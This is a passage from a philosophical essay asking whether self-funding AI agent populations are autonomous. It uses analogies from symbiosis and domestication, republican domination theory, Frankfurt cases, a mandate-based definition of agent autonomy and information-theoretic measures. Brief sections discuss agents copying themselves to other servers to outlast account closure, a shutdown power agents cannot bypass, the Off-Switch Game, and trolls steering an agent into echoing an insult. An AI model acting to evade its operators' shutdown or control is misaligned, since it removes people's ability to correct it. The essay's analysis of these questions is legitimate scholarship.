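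The other organism is the domesticated silkworm, *Bombyx mori*, the caterpillar of a moth that people in China began to breed thousands of years ago. The adult moths can no longer fly, and the caterpillars barely search for food. Farmers bring them mulberry leaves, keep them warm, protect them from predators and put the moths together to mate. But the caterpillar itself digests the leaves, builds its tissues, moults four times, spins a cocoon and turns into a moth. Nobody doubts that it is an organism. Domestication has reduced its agency, because it can do less to find food and escape danger, but its body still maintains itself as fully as a wild moth's does.

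Silkworms also earn their keep, in a way. Farmers sell the silk and spend part of the money on leaves for the next generation, which gives a loop much like that of the hundred agents:

silk → revenue → mulberry leaves → living silkworms → silk

An individual silkworm seldom gains from this. A moth breaks the thread when it leaves its cocoon, so farmers usually heat the cocoons to kill the pupae and leave only some alive to breed. The population still earns its food, much as pooled earnings can keep a population of agents going while individual members shut down.

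A silkworm, however, is autonomous because it rebuilds its own body out of leaves, not because of the loop of silk and money. If a child keeps silkworms as pets and throws away the silk, they are just as autonomous as silkworms on a farm. The hundred agents, by contrast, would no longer pass even Di Paolo and Thompson's test if a charity paid their rent, because they have nothing comparable to a metabolism underneath their economic loop.

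### Do agents that pay for servers build their own niche?

Someone who defends the agents could point out that the agents' rent helps fund new servers. Many organisms also help produce the conditions they live in, and a branch of evolutionary theory deals with how.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the idea in 1983 with two pairs of equations. Let O stand for the state of the organisms and E for the state of their environment. In the picture that Lewontin criticised, organisms change in response to an environment that changes by itself:

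dO/dt = f(O, E)
dE/dt = g(E)

The first equation means that the rate at which organisms change depends on both the organisms and the environment. In the second, the environment's rate of change depends only on the environment. Lewontin replaced the second equation with one in which organisms matter too:

dE/dt = g(O, E)

John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman developed this into a general theory in *Niche Construction* (2003). An organism constructs its niche when it changes the conditions it lives under, by altering its surroundings or moving elsewhere. Earthworms, one of their examples, have kidneys suited to life in fresh water, but by tunnelling and mixing organic matter into the ground they make soil in which they can stay moist. Besides genes, their offspring inherit the improved soil, which Odling-Smee and colleagues call an ecological inheritance.

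AI agents can do the part that involves moving. The hundred agents choose which customers to approach and could look for a cheaper host. EternalSeedBox moves from server to server, but only within one marketplace.

The hundred agents have only a tiny effect on the supply of servers. At $120 a day, they spend $43,800 a year on hosting. If the company takes in $1 billion a year, that is about one part in 23,000 of its revenue, and it would buy almost as many machines without them. If agents became a third of its customers, the company would buy machines because of them, just as silk farmers plant mulberry trees because of silkworms. Lewontin's second equation would then describe the agents well. It would not matter that the company's staff ordered the machines, because niche construction does not require the organism to intend the change or do all the work.

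In a 2004 reply to Laland and others, Richard Dawkins wanted to narrow the term "niche construction" to exclude mere "niche changing", in which the effect on the environment is only a by-product. A beaver's dam creates a lake that benefits the beaver that built it, so natural selection can favour better builders. Plants release oxygen as a by-product, and every animal nearby can breathe it. New servers are more like the oxygen, because the hosting company can rent them to anyone, including the agents' competitors.

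Agents might also leave behind code or instructions that later agents use, which would be closer to the way earthworms change the soil that later worms inherit. On the EvoMap network, however, agents hardly ever reused what others had published.

Even successful niche construction would not make the agents more autonomous. Mitochondria help sustain their host cells far more than any tenant sustains a hosting company, since most human cells would soon die without the energy mitochondria release, yet they have become organelles. A dependent system can be very useful to its supplier and still rely on that supplier to build and copy its parts. Its usefulness may make the two increasingly interdependent until only the larger system is autonomous.

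### Where server hosting falls

We cannot tell from genome size alone which of these organisms keep their autonomy. *Sukunaarchaeum* gets almost everything it uses from a host, and syn3.0 gets nearly every small molecule from its growth medium, but each appears to have its own machinery for turning those supplies into more of itself. *Carsonella* and the mitochondrion are less autonomous because their hosts provide some of that machinery. An organism can also keep the machinery but lose much of its ability to act, as silkworms and well-fed endosymbionts have.

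A hosting company provides things of both kinds. Electricity is like sugar or amino acids, so the agents' need for it does not count against their autonomy. A processor is roughly like a ribosome, because it carries out a program's instructions as a ribosome carries out a gene's. *Sukunaarchaeum* builds its own ribosomes and *Carsonella* may build incomplete ones, but the agents build no processors. In this respect, a program that copies itself from one rented server to the next is most like a virus, which brings its own instructions and relies on its host's machinery to carry them out. Unlike a virus, the agents pay for the machinery they use, but they do not renew it.

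The agents do much better on regulation. They can raise their prices, turn down bad jobs and look for new customers, whereas *Carsonella* can barely regulate its own genes. The argument that an endosymbiont has no reason to act because all its needs are met therefore does not apply to them. But none of the organisms described here has so much control over its dealings with the outside world while doing so little to build itself. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has made its own sensors and flagella, while the agents look for customers using equipment made entirely by others.

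Biology therefore supports the reply to the objection only in part. It shows that a system can take all its energy and materials from others, even from people who prepare them by hand, and still be autonomous. It does not similarly support calling a system autonomous when it also receives the finished machinery it runs on, as an AI collective hosted on an operator's servers does.

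## Does it matter that the supplier can decide to stop?

The objection from dependence relies on the claim that revocability, a supplier's ability to decide to end the supply, is worse for autonomy than need alone. A plant needs sunlight, but the sun cannot decide to withhold it. An employee of the hosting company, however, can read a complaint about the hundred agents and close their account the same afternoon.

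A supplier's power to cut off a service is different from the risk that the service will stop. Suppose one data centre stands on a flood plain, where each year there is a 2% chance that a flood will destroy the agents' servers. Another stands on a hill, but each year there is a 2% chance that its owner will close the agents' account. The agents have the same chance of lasting ten years at both sites, 0.98¹⁰ or about 82%. Similarly, a drought kills a plant as surely as a cancelled account stops an agent, and nobody thinks plants in dry countries are less autonomous than plants beside rivers. If the owner's choice matters, it must be for some reason other than the risk.

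It matters partly because an owner can make the supply depend on what the agents do. The owner might threaten to close the account unless they stop translating manuals for a rival company. The agents would then have a reason to turn down that work, even if the owner never carried out the threat. A flood could also cut off the supply, but nobody could use it as a threat unless they controlled the dam. The owner's ability to choose can also help the agents, because they can offer the owner more rent to continue, while no offer would stop a flood.

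### Plants that cut support to their bacteria

Some biological suppliers also respond to what they get in return. Legumes such as peas and soybeans house soil bacteria called rhizobia in nodules, small swellings on their roots. The bacteria fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas from the air into ammonia that the plant can use, and the plant gives them carbon compounds in exchange. *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential* describes how the bacteria multiply inside a nodule and return to the soil when the nodule dies.

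This exchange favours "cheaters", strains that use the plant's carbon but fix little nitrogen. *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* points out that rhizobia can divide within hours, whereas a legume takes months or years to reproduce, so cheaters are much more likely to evolve among the bacteria than among plants. Biologists therefore predicted that the partnership would decay unless plants could penalise cheating bacteria.

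Toby Kiers and colleagues tested this idea on soybeans in *Host sanctions and the legume–rhizobium mutualism* (2003). They replaced the air around a strain that normally fixes nitrogen with a mixture of argon and oxygen. With almost no nitrogen gas to fix, the bacteria became in effect cheaters, although their genes had not changed. The researchers did this to whole plants, to half of a plant's root system, and to individual nodules. Bacteria that could not fix nitrogen had about half the reproductive success of those that could. The half-root and single-nodule experiments matter most, because a whole plant deprived of nitrogen might be too weak to feed its bacteria. Measurements suggested that the soybeans had reduced the oxygen supply to the nodules that were not fixing nitrogen.

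Later evidence is more mixed. *Control of the rhizobium–legume symbiosis by the plant nitrogen demand* reviews similar experiments in which nodules that stopped fixing nitrogen soon stopped growing. It also cites studies of soybeans and of *Medicago*, a relative of clover, in which mutant bacteria that could not fix nitrogen did not necessarily reproduce less. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* separates sanctions from partner selection, in which a plant forms more nodules with some strains than with others, and describes the evidence for sanctions as less clear.

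The penalty can also depend on which other strains are available. Westhoek and colleagues (2021) found that peas supported a mediocre strain when the only other strain fixed no nitrogen, but cut its carbon supply when a better strain was available. *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia* (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a poor strain could escape the penalty by sharing a nodule with a good one. Peas given pairs of strains chosen from three sanctioned whole nodules rather than single cells, so a poor strain in a mixed nodule may escape, much as an idle agent can keep running on an account that other agents pay for.

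Rhizobia on reduced oxygen are still organisms. They build their own membranes and proteins, and those that survive the nodule can live in the soil without a plant. In peas, however, the cells that fix nitrogen change permanently and can no longer multiply, so only unchanged cells from the nodule return to the soil. Still, a cell that cannot reproduce can maintain itself, as a sterile mule does. A supply that depends on performance therefore does not remove organisational autonomy.

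A legume responds to a nodule according to how much nitrogen it receives, and it cannot change its plans and cut off a productive one. It therefore resembles a billing program more than an employee, who can close a profitable account. A technician who feeds a laboratory bacterium can also decide to stop, yet the bacterium still repairs its own membrane. The supplier's discretion therefore does not remove the recipient's organisational autonomy, though it may take away something else.

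### The kindly master

Republican political philosophers argue that people lack liberty when their choices depend on someone else's discretion. According to Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, a person suffers domination in a choice if someone else has the power to interfere in it "at will, or more or less at will". Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets the worker speak. The worker has latitude but not liberty, because the worker can speak only with the employer's permission.

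The classic case is a slave with a kindly master who never interferes. In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit says that, for the Romans, having a "boss" was enough to make someone unfree. On this view, the slave is unfree even if the master is kind for life. The hundred agents would be in a similar position if the owner of the hosting company liked them and had never thought of closing their account.

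Republicans care only about dependence on another's will, so Pettit prefers the word "independency" to "independence", which suggests self-sufficiency. A farmer can need rain and still be free, but may not be free if drawing water requires a landlord's permission. This gives republicans a principled reason to treat the owner on the hill differently from the flood.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think a separate idea of domination is unnecessary. In their view, people are unfree to the extent that others prevent them from acting, or probably would. This explains why most slaves are very unfree. A slave might be able to insult the master, or to avoid a beating, but probably could not do both. Counting the combinations of actions open to someone therefore reveals restrictions that no one has yet enforced. If a master would never interfere, whatever the slave did, Carter and Kramer would say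 that the master takes away very little of the slave's freedom.

In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit argued against measuring freedom by the probability of interference. If freedom were only a low chance of interference, people could make themselves freer by flattering whoever had power over them. Suppose the agents send the hosting company's owner a cheerful message every month, and this cuts the yearly chance of closure from 5% to 1%. They are safer, but it would be odd to call them more independent of the owner. Carter and Kramer can reply that the agents have lost an option, since they cannot stop sending the messages and stay as safe. That is a good reply wherever safety depends on pleasing someone. The real disagreement is over an owner whose goodwill is unconditional, a case the reply does not cover.

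Pettit also answers the complaint that republicans worry about mere possibilities. The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that if possible interference is enough for domination, everyone is dominated, because any group might band together against anyone. Pettit distinguishes what an existing agent can do from the possibility that such an agent might come to exist. The hosting company can close the account today, so it already has power over the AI agents. A hostile rival that might buy the company next year has no such power until it does. Pettit adds that people dominate others only if they know about their power, so a cleaner who does not know which plug supplies the AI agents' servers could stop them by accident but does not dominate them.

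*Non-domination and pure negative liberty* (2012) argues that Pettit's response to Carter and Kramer leads to a dilemma. One way out is to concede that domination does not limit people's freedom when they regard it as consistent with their own best interests. Republicans would find this hard to concede, because the slave of a kindly master might sincerely regard domination that way.

Probability is the right measure for predicting how long the hundred agents will last. But the objection from dependence is about who controls whether they last, and a low probability of closure does not show that. Pettit's view therefore better explains why the operator's decision seems important. It explains this by the relation between the operator and the agents, which could be the same whether or not the agents are self-maintaining individuals.

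### An intervener who never acts

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a case in which unused power seems to make no difference. He used it to argue against the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects this principle with everyday excuses such as "I had no choice".

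*Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (Frankfurt, 1969) begins with Jones, who decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones is responsible for the action if he acts on his original decision, even though the threat would have been enough to make him act, but not if he panics, forgets that decision and acts only out of fear. The threat is the same in both versions, so his responsibility depends on whether it explains what he did.

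A critic could say that Jones was still able to defy the threat, so Frankfurt changes the example. A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action but prefers not to reveal himself. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two decisions. If Jones is about to decide the wrong way, Black will hypnotize him or manipulate Jones's brain to make him decide and act as Black wants. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, because everything happened just as it would have in Black's absence.

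Like Black's unused power to intervene, the hosting company's power to close the account does not explain the agents' choices if they choose their jobs without regard to what the company might do. If they avoid certain customers because they fear closure, the power does affect their choices, and they are more like the Jones who panicked. An observer may not be able to tell from the agents' behaviour which is the case.

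In another respect, the company is unlike Black, who contributes nothing to what Jones does. The company doesn't use its option to stop, but it runs the agents' servers continuously, and they could not work without it. Frankfurt's example therefore supports the claim that the agents' choices can be their own, but not the claim that they keep themselves going without help.

Philosophers still dispute whether the example refutes the principle. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* discusses the objection that Jones keeps a "flicker" of an alternative, since he could still have given the sign that would trigger the intervention. Frankfurt replies that an involuntary sign is not a decision, so it is too slight to make Jones responsible. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, objects that the example is inconsistent, because nothing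 could cause a person to perform an action they cannot avoid performing. On this view, what Black produced would not be Jones's action.

Neither objection weakens the comparison with the hosting company much. The company cannot make the agents translate a particular manual. It can only stop all their translation work, so they still have real alternatives while they run. The comparison depends only on Frankfurt's more modest point that a power which plays no part in producing an action does not change where the action came from.

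Frankfurt and Pettit can therefore both be right, because Frankfurt is judging the source of Jones's action while Pettit is judging Jones's standing towards Black. Jones acts for his own reasons, even though Black dominates him by knowingly having the power to interfere in his choice whenever he likes. Similarly, a slave who composes a song is its author, even though the owner's power to forbid the song leaves the slave unfree.

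The enactivist test is closer to Frankfurt's verdict, except that it takes account of some interveners who never act, such as the fond owner who would cover any shortfall in the agents' rent. Precariousness depends on what would keep a process going without the network's support, not on who could end it. An intervener who would rescue the agents therefore weakens their claim to organisational autonomy, but one who could only destroy them does not affect it. This is nearly the reverse of what the objection from dependence assumes.

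### Autonomy as the absence of retained authority

Ferreira's *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines autonomy by whether another party has authority over the agent, not by whether that party can stop it. This authority takes the form of a mandate, a record of what the agent may do on someone's behalf. That person, the principal, creates the mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it. Ferreira writes J_t for the mandate at time t, and calls an agent autonomous if nobody holds an operative mandate over it (J_t = ∅) and delegated if somebody does (J_t ≠ ∅).

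Three things that people often associate with autonomy do not affect this classification.

- Where the goals came from. A designer can give an agent its goals, and the agent is autonomous if the designer then gives up authority over how it pursues them.
- Who owns the agent. An owner who keeps it running and can shut it down does not thereby hold a mandate.
- Whether the agent is self-sufficient. A driverless car may need no help on the road, but it is a delegated agent if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

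The definition applies only to systems that count as agents. Ferreira requires, among other things, that an agent weigh how much a situation matters instead of testing it against a fixed rule. A thermostat fails this requirement, and EternalSeedBox probably does too, because its members follow fixed rules.

If the hundred agents do qualify, their classification depends on whether anyone has the right to change their instructions. A developer who launched them to earn money and kept that right is their principal, even if the developer has not contacted them for a year. If the developer gave up that right and nobody else acquired it, the agents are autonomous. The hosting company can close their account in either case.

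Ferreira distinguishes the power to revoke an agent's mandate from the power to shut it down because different people may hold them. Revoking the mandate ends the agent's authority to act for someone, while shutting it down ends its operation. A customer might be able to revoke the mandate of an agent that a software company runs. Ferreira also requires every deployed agent, including an autonomous one, to have an identifiable owner with a shutdown power that the agent cannot bypass. On this theory, premise 4 of the objection is false, since an autonomous agent's existence is supposed to depend on someone's decision.

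An agent might have a reason to keep its off-switch working. Ferreira discusses the Off-Switch Game, a model in which a robot is uncertain what a person wants. The robot treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that carrying on would be a mistake, so it can do better by leaving the switch alone. The person would still have power over the robot under Pettit's definition. But that power helps the robot achieve its own aim of doing what the person wants, which makes it harder to see what the robot has lost.

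The weakness of Ferreira's definition is that an owner can command agents by threatening to shut them down. Suppose the hosting company tells the agents to stop working for a rival or lose their account. The company has created no record of authorisation and has not asked the agents to act on its behalf, so under this definition they apparently remain autonomous even if they obey. Pettit would count the threat as interference. Ferreira's definition is useful for deciding who must answer for an agent, but it does not measure how much control others have over that agent.

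Ferreira's definition also differs from the enactivist account. An agent whose goals came from a designer who has since given up all authority is autonomous under that definition. Enactivists would still call the agent heteronomous if those goals had nothing to do with its own maintenance, because the absence of a principal does not give a system norms of its own.

### Can operators really stop at will?

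The objection's third premise is that the people who supply the agents can withdraw that supply at will. Contracts, law and money can all limit their freedom to do so.

If the hosting contract required thirty days' notice, the agents could use that time to copy their programs to another company's servers, which they could not do after a same-day closure. However, notice only delays the company's decision. A contract that allowed closure only for unpaid rent or illegal activity would limit the decision itself. The company could still switch off the servers for another reason, but it would have to pay damages.

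Pettit regards such limits as the main remedy for domination. Employment law can stop an employer from firing people for their opinions, and contract law can stop a stronger party from breaking its promises. He compares these laws to antibodies, which make a person immune simply by being present. Legal protection makes an employee less dominated even if neither side ever mentions it.

Agents cannot use this protection directly, because a person or company has to hold the contract for them. If the hosting company broke the contract, the account holder could sue but might choose not to. The account holder could also cancel the contract and keep the refund. The agents would therefore still depend on the account holder, even though the law protects the account holder from the hosting company. To protect the agents, a court would have to limit what the account holder may do, for example through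 a trust that obliges someone to spend the money on keeping the agents running.

The company's need for revenue is a weaker check. The hundred agents pay too little rent for their departure to matter to a large company. Even if agent populations together supplied a third of its revenue, closing this one account would cost it almost nothing. Revenue would give the agents meaningful protection only if the other populations responded to the closure by leaving too. The peas suggest a further limit. They cut off a mediocre strain when a better one was available, and a company with a waiting list can likewise replace any tenant without losing rent.

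Even the prospect of a large financial loss does not obviously remove the power to interfere, since a master who would lose money by selling a slave is still a master. But Pettit accepts that social norms, or the prospect of losing other people's esteem, may be enough to restrain the powerful without any law. If so, a large and predictable loss of revenue should also provide some restraint. This brings Pettit closer to Carter and Kramer, since such deterrents work by making interference unlikely. A loss that others can impose still differs from one that depends on the company's circumstances. Tenants who can sue or leave together have some control over the company, while those who are safe only because it is short of money lose their protection when its finances improve.

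How far Premise 3 is true therefore depends on the arrangement. It is nearly true of the hundred agents, whose host can close their single account without notice. It would be much less true of a population with a long contract, an account holder bound by law to protect it, and enough bargaining power to make closure expensive. None of these protections would give the population organisational autonomy, just as a museum's legal duty to preserve a steam engine for a century does not make the engine maintain itself.

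### Domination without interests

Calling the hosting company's power "domination" suggests that it wrongs the agents. But Pettit agrees with Kolodny that domination matters only when its victims are natural persons, and he assumes that the domination of a collective matters because of its effect on the individuals in it. Unlike a village or a trade union, a population of AI agents has no human members, so on this view its domination would matter only if the agents themselves could be victims.

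Pettit also distinguishes dominating a choice from dominating a person. A choice requires only a set of options that are up to the agent, and the hundred agents have such options in some sense when they decide which customers to approach. The hosting company can remove all these options. But a dominated person is vulnerable in the basic liberties, the choices that people need in order to flourish in their society, such as moving house or associating with others. Nobody has shown that a software agent can flourish, so the company's power over the agents' choices may be as real as an employer's power over a worker without wronging the agents.

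Other people may still have a complaint. The person who holds the agents' account may rely on their earnings, and customers may rely on their translations. A company that can end the service on a whim has power over these people too. They are natural persons, so Pettit's theory applies to them without assuming anything about the agents' inner lives.

Kolodny's own theory would exclude the agents more firmly. As Pettit reports it, the deeper evil is subordination, which means ranking as another person's inferior. Subordination can arise only between natural persons, and neither a hosting company nor an agent population is a natural person. Pettit infers from this theory that a stronger party could end subordination by refusing to use or endorse its power, whereas he himself holds that a kind master is still a master until the law changes.

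The objection from dependence faces a difficulty, because the wrongness of domination gives no reason to infer that a dominated system lacks organisational autonomy. Slavery is a grave wrong partly because a slave has a life that can go well or badly. Enactivists trace such interests to organisational autonomy, although Villalobos and Ward dispute that closure can produce them. If the enactivists are right and the agents lack this autonomy, the hosting company's power cannot wrong them as it would wrong a person, because nothing is good or bad for them. If the agents have it, the company's power has evidently not prevented them from having it.

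But organisational autonomy would not be enough to make the agents victims. A bacterium has it, yet hardly anyone thinks that the technician wrongs a bacterium by being able to destroy it at will.

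## When does supplying a population become steering it?

Operators can stop the hundred agents or change what they do while they keep working. The hosting company can stop them by closing their account, and a developer can change what they do by rewriting their prompts, the written instructions that their language model receives.

Supplying a population and steering it are separate powers. An electricity company supplies the data centre without knowing what the agents do. Internet trolls steered a Spore.fun agent when they got it to echo an insult, although they supplied neither its servers nor its money. The objection from dependence shows that outsiders keep the agents in existence, but the agents are heteronomous only if outsiders set their boundaries, activity or norms.

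### Instructions and triggers

In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson described the organisation of a heteronomous system as "defined by input-output information flow and external mechanisms of control". Villalobos and Dewhurst quote this definition along with Thompson's example of an automatic bank machine, which pays out $50 when a customer asks for $50. Cells, animals and ant colonies, by contrast, determine their own behaviour as they deal with their surroundings.

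Autonomous systems also respond to outside events, so Thompson distinguishes instructions, which specify what a system will do, from perturbations, which disturb the system but leave its own dynamics to determine the response. For example, sugar affects how a bacterium swims only because the bacterium has sensors for it. By this standard, the hundred agents look heteronomous when they obey a prompt to fix bugs, and more autonomous when they switch to fixing bugs because the price of translations has fallen.

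Villalobos and Dewhurst show that this contrast is hard to maintain. They trace it to Maturana's structural determinism, the view that a system's own structure determines everything that happens in it. Outside events can trigger a change but cannot determine what it will be. Maturana applied this view to every physical system, living or not. A light touch does nothing to a marble table but can open a program on a phone, because the two objects have different structures.

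If Maturana is right, nobody instructs the bank machine either, because its circuits determine what pressing a key does. Villalobos and Dewhurst extend the point to universal Turing machines, which can carry out any program written on their tape, but only because of how they are designed. Similarly, a prompt telling the agents to stop translating manuals works only because a company trained their language model to follow such prompts. If outside events only ever trigger changes, every physical system is self-determining in Thompson's sense, and the contrast between instructing and triggering does not distinguish self-determining systems from others.

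Maturana's view still allows some outsiders to have more influence than others over what the agents do. If a developer can get any of twenty kinds of work from the agents by naming it in a prompt, the developer decides which kind they do, even though the prompt works because of their model's structure. Someone who can only cut off the agents' electricity has much less choice over what they do.

What maintains the responsive structure also matters. A bacterium's metabolism maintains its sugar sensors, which help the bacterium feed. A bank maintains the keys of its cash machine for customers, and the keys would work just as well if every withdrawal shortened the machine's life. This difference does not depend on who designed the structure. People designed the genome of the laboratory cell syn3.0, but the cell makes the proteins that the genome specifies.

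The agents' readiness to follow prompts resembles the keys of the cash machine. The company that trained the model built in that readiness for its customers, and the agents' earnings do nothing to maintain it. If the agents obeyed a prompt to give away all their savings, their own structure would produce the response, as Maturana says, but it would serve a norm unrelated to their survival.

Thompson's definition also mentions input and output. Villalobos and Dewhurst argue that a closed loop, such as a thermostat's, has neither. A developer who reads each day's sales before revising the prompts forms such a loop with the agents. The agents would follow the developer's orders even without that loop, if the developer never looked at the results, so a closed loop does not show that nobody is steering.

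### Living by norms that others made

Taking norms from outside may be compatible with autonomy. Steiner and Stewart argued in 2009 that human social life depends on heteronomy, which means living by norms that are impersonal, inherited and largely independent of any individual, such as the rules of a language. These norms restrict people, but they also make new kinds of action possible. For example, nobody could make a promise without an existing practice of promising. Steiner and Stewart therefore conclude that full autonomy requires heteronomy.

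They do not mean that all obedience is good for autonomy. They quote the philosopher Paul Ricoeur, who contrasted a master who dominates a slave with a "master of justice" who has a disciple. Ricoeur thought only the disciple's kind of heteronomy belongs within autonomy.

Cowley and Gahrn-Andersen (2015), in *Deflating Autonomy*, object that Steiner and Stewart still picture a closed individual who receives norms from outside. They trace this picture to Varela's model of autonomy and deny that organisational closure applies to most human cognition. They argue that children learn to connect their experience with languages, tools and institutions, and that the resulting way of life sustains people and depends on them. Gahrn-Andersen and Cowley (2017), in *Phenomenology & Sociality*, develop this account by examining how children and caregivers interact.

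The reply is mainly about what a person is like before taking up shared norms. It is consistent with people living by norms they did not make, and Cowley and Gahrn-Andersen themselves speak of a "human kind of heteronomy". A defender of the hundred agents can therefore draw on both sides. If living by norms that come from others does not disqualify people from autonomy, then the outside origin of the agents' norms is not enough to disqualify them.

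However, the human case begins with a living body. Table manners, for example, shape a hunger that the child had before learning them. Cowley and Gahrn-Andersen likewise start from a kind of self-maintenance that they find even in bacteria. The hundred agents have much less for social norms to build on, since the closest thing they have to a need is the rent.

The agents' norms come mostly from prices, terms of service and what customers want. Of these, prices most resemble Steiner and Stewart's impersonal norms. In a large market, no single person sets the price of a translation, and the agents must work out how to respond to it. Prices also affect whether the agents can pay for their servers, so following them can help the population keep running.

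A customer's wants are more specific. Someone who orders a manual in formal Spanish decides a good deal about that job, but the agents who write it don't thereby adopt the customer's broader aims, any more than a plumber adopts a householder's aims by fitting a tap where the householder wants it. Agents that turn down unprofitable customers are judging them by a standard of their own, or at least by one that fits the agents' needs, though a developer may have written that standard into the agents' prompts. Agents that tried to please every customer, even at a loss, would be heteronomous in a much stronger sense.

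A hosting company writes its own terms of service and can change them overnight, although they resemble laws in applying to all its tenants. Nobody has that power over the grammar of Spanish or the practice of promising. People jointly keep languages and customs going by using them, but the hundred agents have no part in making the company's terms, which would be the same if the agents had never existed.

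### Three operators

Whether an operator steers the agents depends on what it does besides supplying them. Suppose three operators each sell computing to agents for $120 a day. The first lets the agents use it for anything, the second forbids them to write advertising emails, and the third rewrites their prompts every morning to set the day's work.

The flat-rate seller provides only material openness, the flow of energy from outside that any active system needs. The agents can use the power for translation as easily as for fixing bugs. If the price rises, they may have to change their work to cover it, but the seller does not choose the new work.

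The ban on advertising emails is a constraint in roughly Montévil and Mossio's sense, because it changes how the agents work and stays the same however much work they do. It comes from outside the population, as a laboratory dish comes from outside a bacterium. It removes one option and leaves the agents to choose among the others.

An operator who rewrites the agents' prompts controls what work they do, and could have had them do different work by writing different prompts. Even this control is not total, because the agents may still decide how to carry out the work.

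Supplying a population can gradually become steering it. A company that bans one of eight kinds of work still leaves the agents a choice, but if it bans seven, it has chosen their work without touching their prompts. A seller that charges double for translating a rival's manuals is also steering, because its price penalises a particular choice. An operator who edits a prompt only to correct the spelling, however, may control nothing important.

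Even strict control does not necessarily end a system's organisational autonomy. A horse that follows its rider's directions still repairs its own body. But the hundred agents keep running only through their work, so an operator who sets that work controls what keeps them running. Steering therefore threatens their claim to autonomy more than it threatens a horse's.

### How much of the next state comes from outside?

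Information theory can be used to measure how much a population's next state depends on its own past and how much on its surroundings. Bertschinger, Olbrich, Ay and Jost (2008) tentatively propose such a measure in *Autonomy*. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020) use closely related quantities in *The information theory of individuality* to look for individuals, including those without a membrane or other physical boundary.

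The basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable's value, measured in bits. If X takes each value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is how much learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X.

Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), is how much Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. For example, suppose one newspaper copies its weather forecast from another. The copy has some mutual information with tomorrow's weather, but none conditional on the original, because someone who has read the original learns nothing more about the weather from the copy.

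Let Xₙ be the state of the population on day n, and Eₙ the state of its environment. With the letter X for the system, the three measures that Krakauer and colleagues use are

A∗ = I(Xₙ₊₁; Xₙ)
A = I(Xₙ₊₁; Xₙ | Eₙ)
nC = I(Xₙ₊₁; Eₙ | Xₙ)

A∗ measures how well the population's present state predicts its next one. A measures how much the present state improves a prediction already based on the environment. nC, short for "non-closure", measures how much the environment improves a prediction already based on the population's present state.

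Bertschinger and colleagues' first measure takes account of more of the environment's history. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, writes it out as a difference between two entropies. For a single past step, it is the same as A:

A = H(Xₙ₊₁ | Eₙ) − H(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ, Eₙ)

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) calls the first entropy "non-heteronomy" because it is the uncertainty that remains when the environment is known. Non-heteronomy alone is not enough for autonomy. If the agents chose their work each morning by a random number, neither the environment nor their own past would determine it. Subtracting the second entropy removes this randomness, so A is 0 in this case.

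The measures are related by an equation for everything that the population and its environment together predict:

I(Xₙ₊₁; Xₙ, Eₙ) = A∗ + nC = A + I(Xₙ₊₁; Eₙ)

Some information may be available from both the population and the environment. A∗ attributes this shared information to the population, while A attributes it to the environment. Bertschinger and colleagues recommend A when the system cannot influence its environment and A∗ when it fully controls it. When the system only partly controls its environment, observation does not show which attribution is right.

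Krakauer and colleagues call A∗ "organismal" and A "colonial" individuality. These labels deserve little weight, because in an earlier version of the work, *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2014), Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues expected organisms to score highly on A and colonies to score highly on A∗ − A.

Researchers can also compute measures of this kind for software. In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment*, Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues (2022) tracked these measures while agents learned to collect food in a grid world or to imitate a sequence of actions.

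### Four populations compared

Suppose all hundred agents do the same kind of work on any given day, either translating or fixing bugs, and do each equally often over the years. Their next day's work, Xₙ₊₁, then has an entropy of 1 bit.

First consider a self-directed population. It repeats the previous day's work with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Its environment, E, is the supply of computing, which is always on. Someone who knows today's work still has some uncertainty about tomorrow's:

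H(Xₙ₊₁ | Xₙ) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.469 bits

The population's past therefore gives 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about its next state. The supply gives none, because it never changes.

Now suppose an operator tosses a coin every evening and writes an order into the agents' prompts, to translate if the coin lands heads and to fix bugs if it lands tails. Here E is the order, and the agents always obey it. The order gives 1 bit of information about the next day's work, and the agents' past gives none.

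The measures can mislead when an operator gives orders in either of two other ways. A habitual operator might repeat the previous order with probability 0.9 instead of tossing a coin. Another operator might toss a coin to choose between the orders "same as today" and "switch".

| Population | A∗ | A | nC | Information from E alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed, supply always on | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
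| Obeys coin-toss orders | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys habitual orders | 0.531 | 0 | 0.469 | 1 |
| Obeys "same" or "switch" orders | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A∗ assigns the same autonomy to the population that obeys habitual orders as to the self-directed one. But the obedient population's past predicts its future only because the operator seldom changes the order. The measure A corrects this mistake, because once the order is known, the agents' past adds nothing to the prediction.

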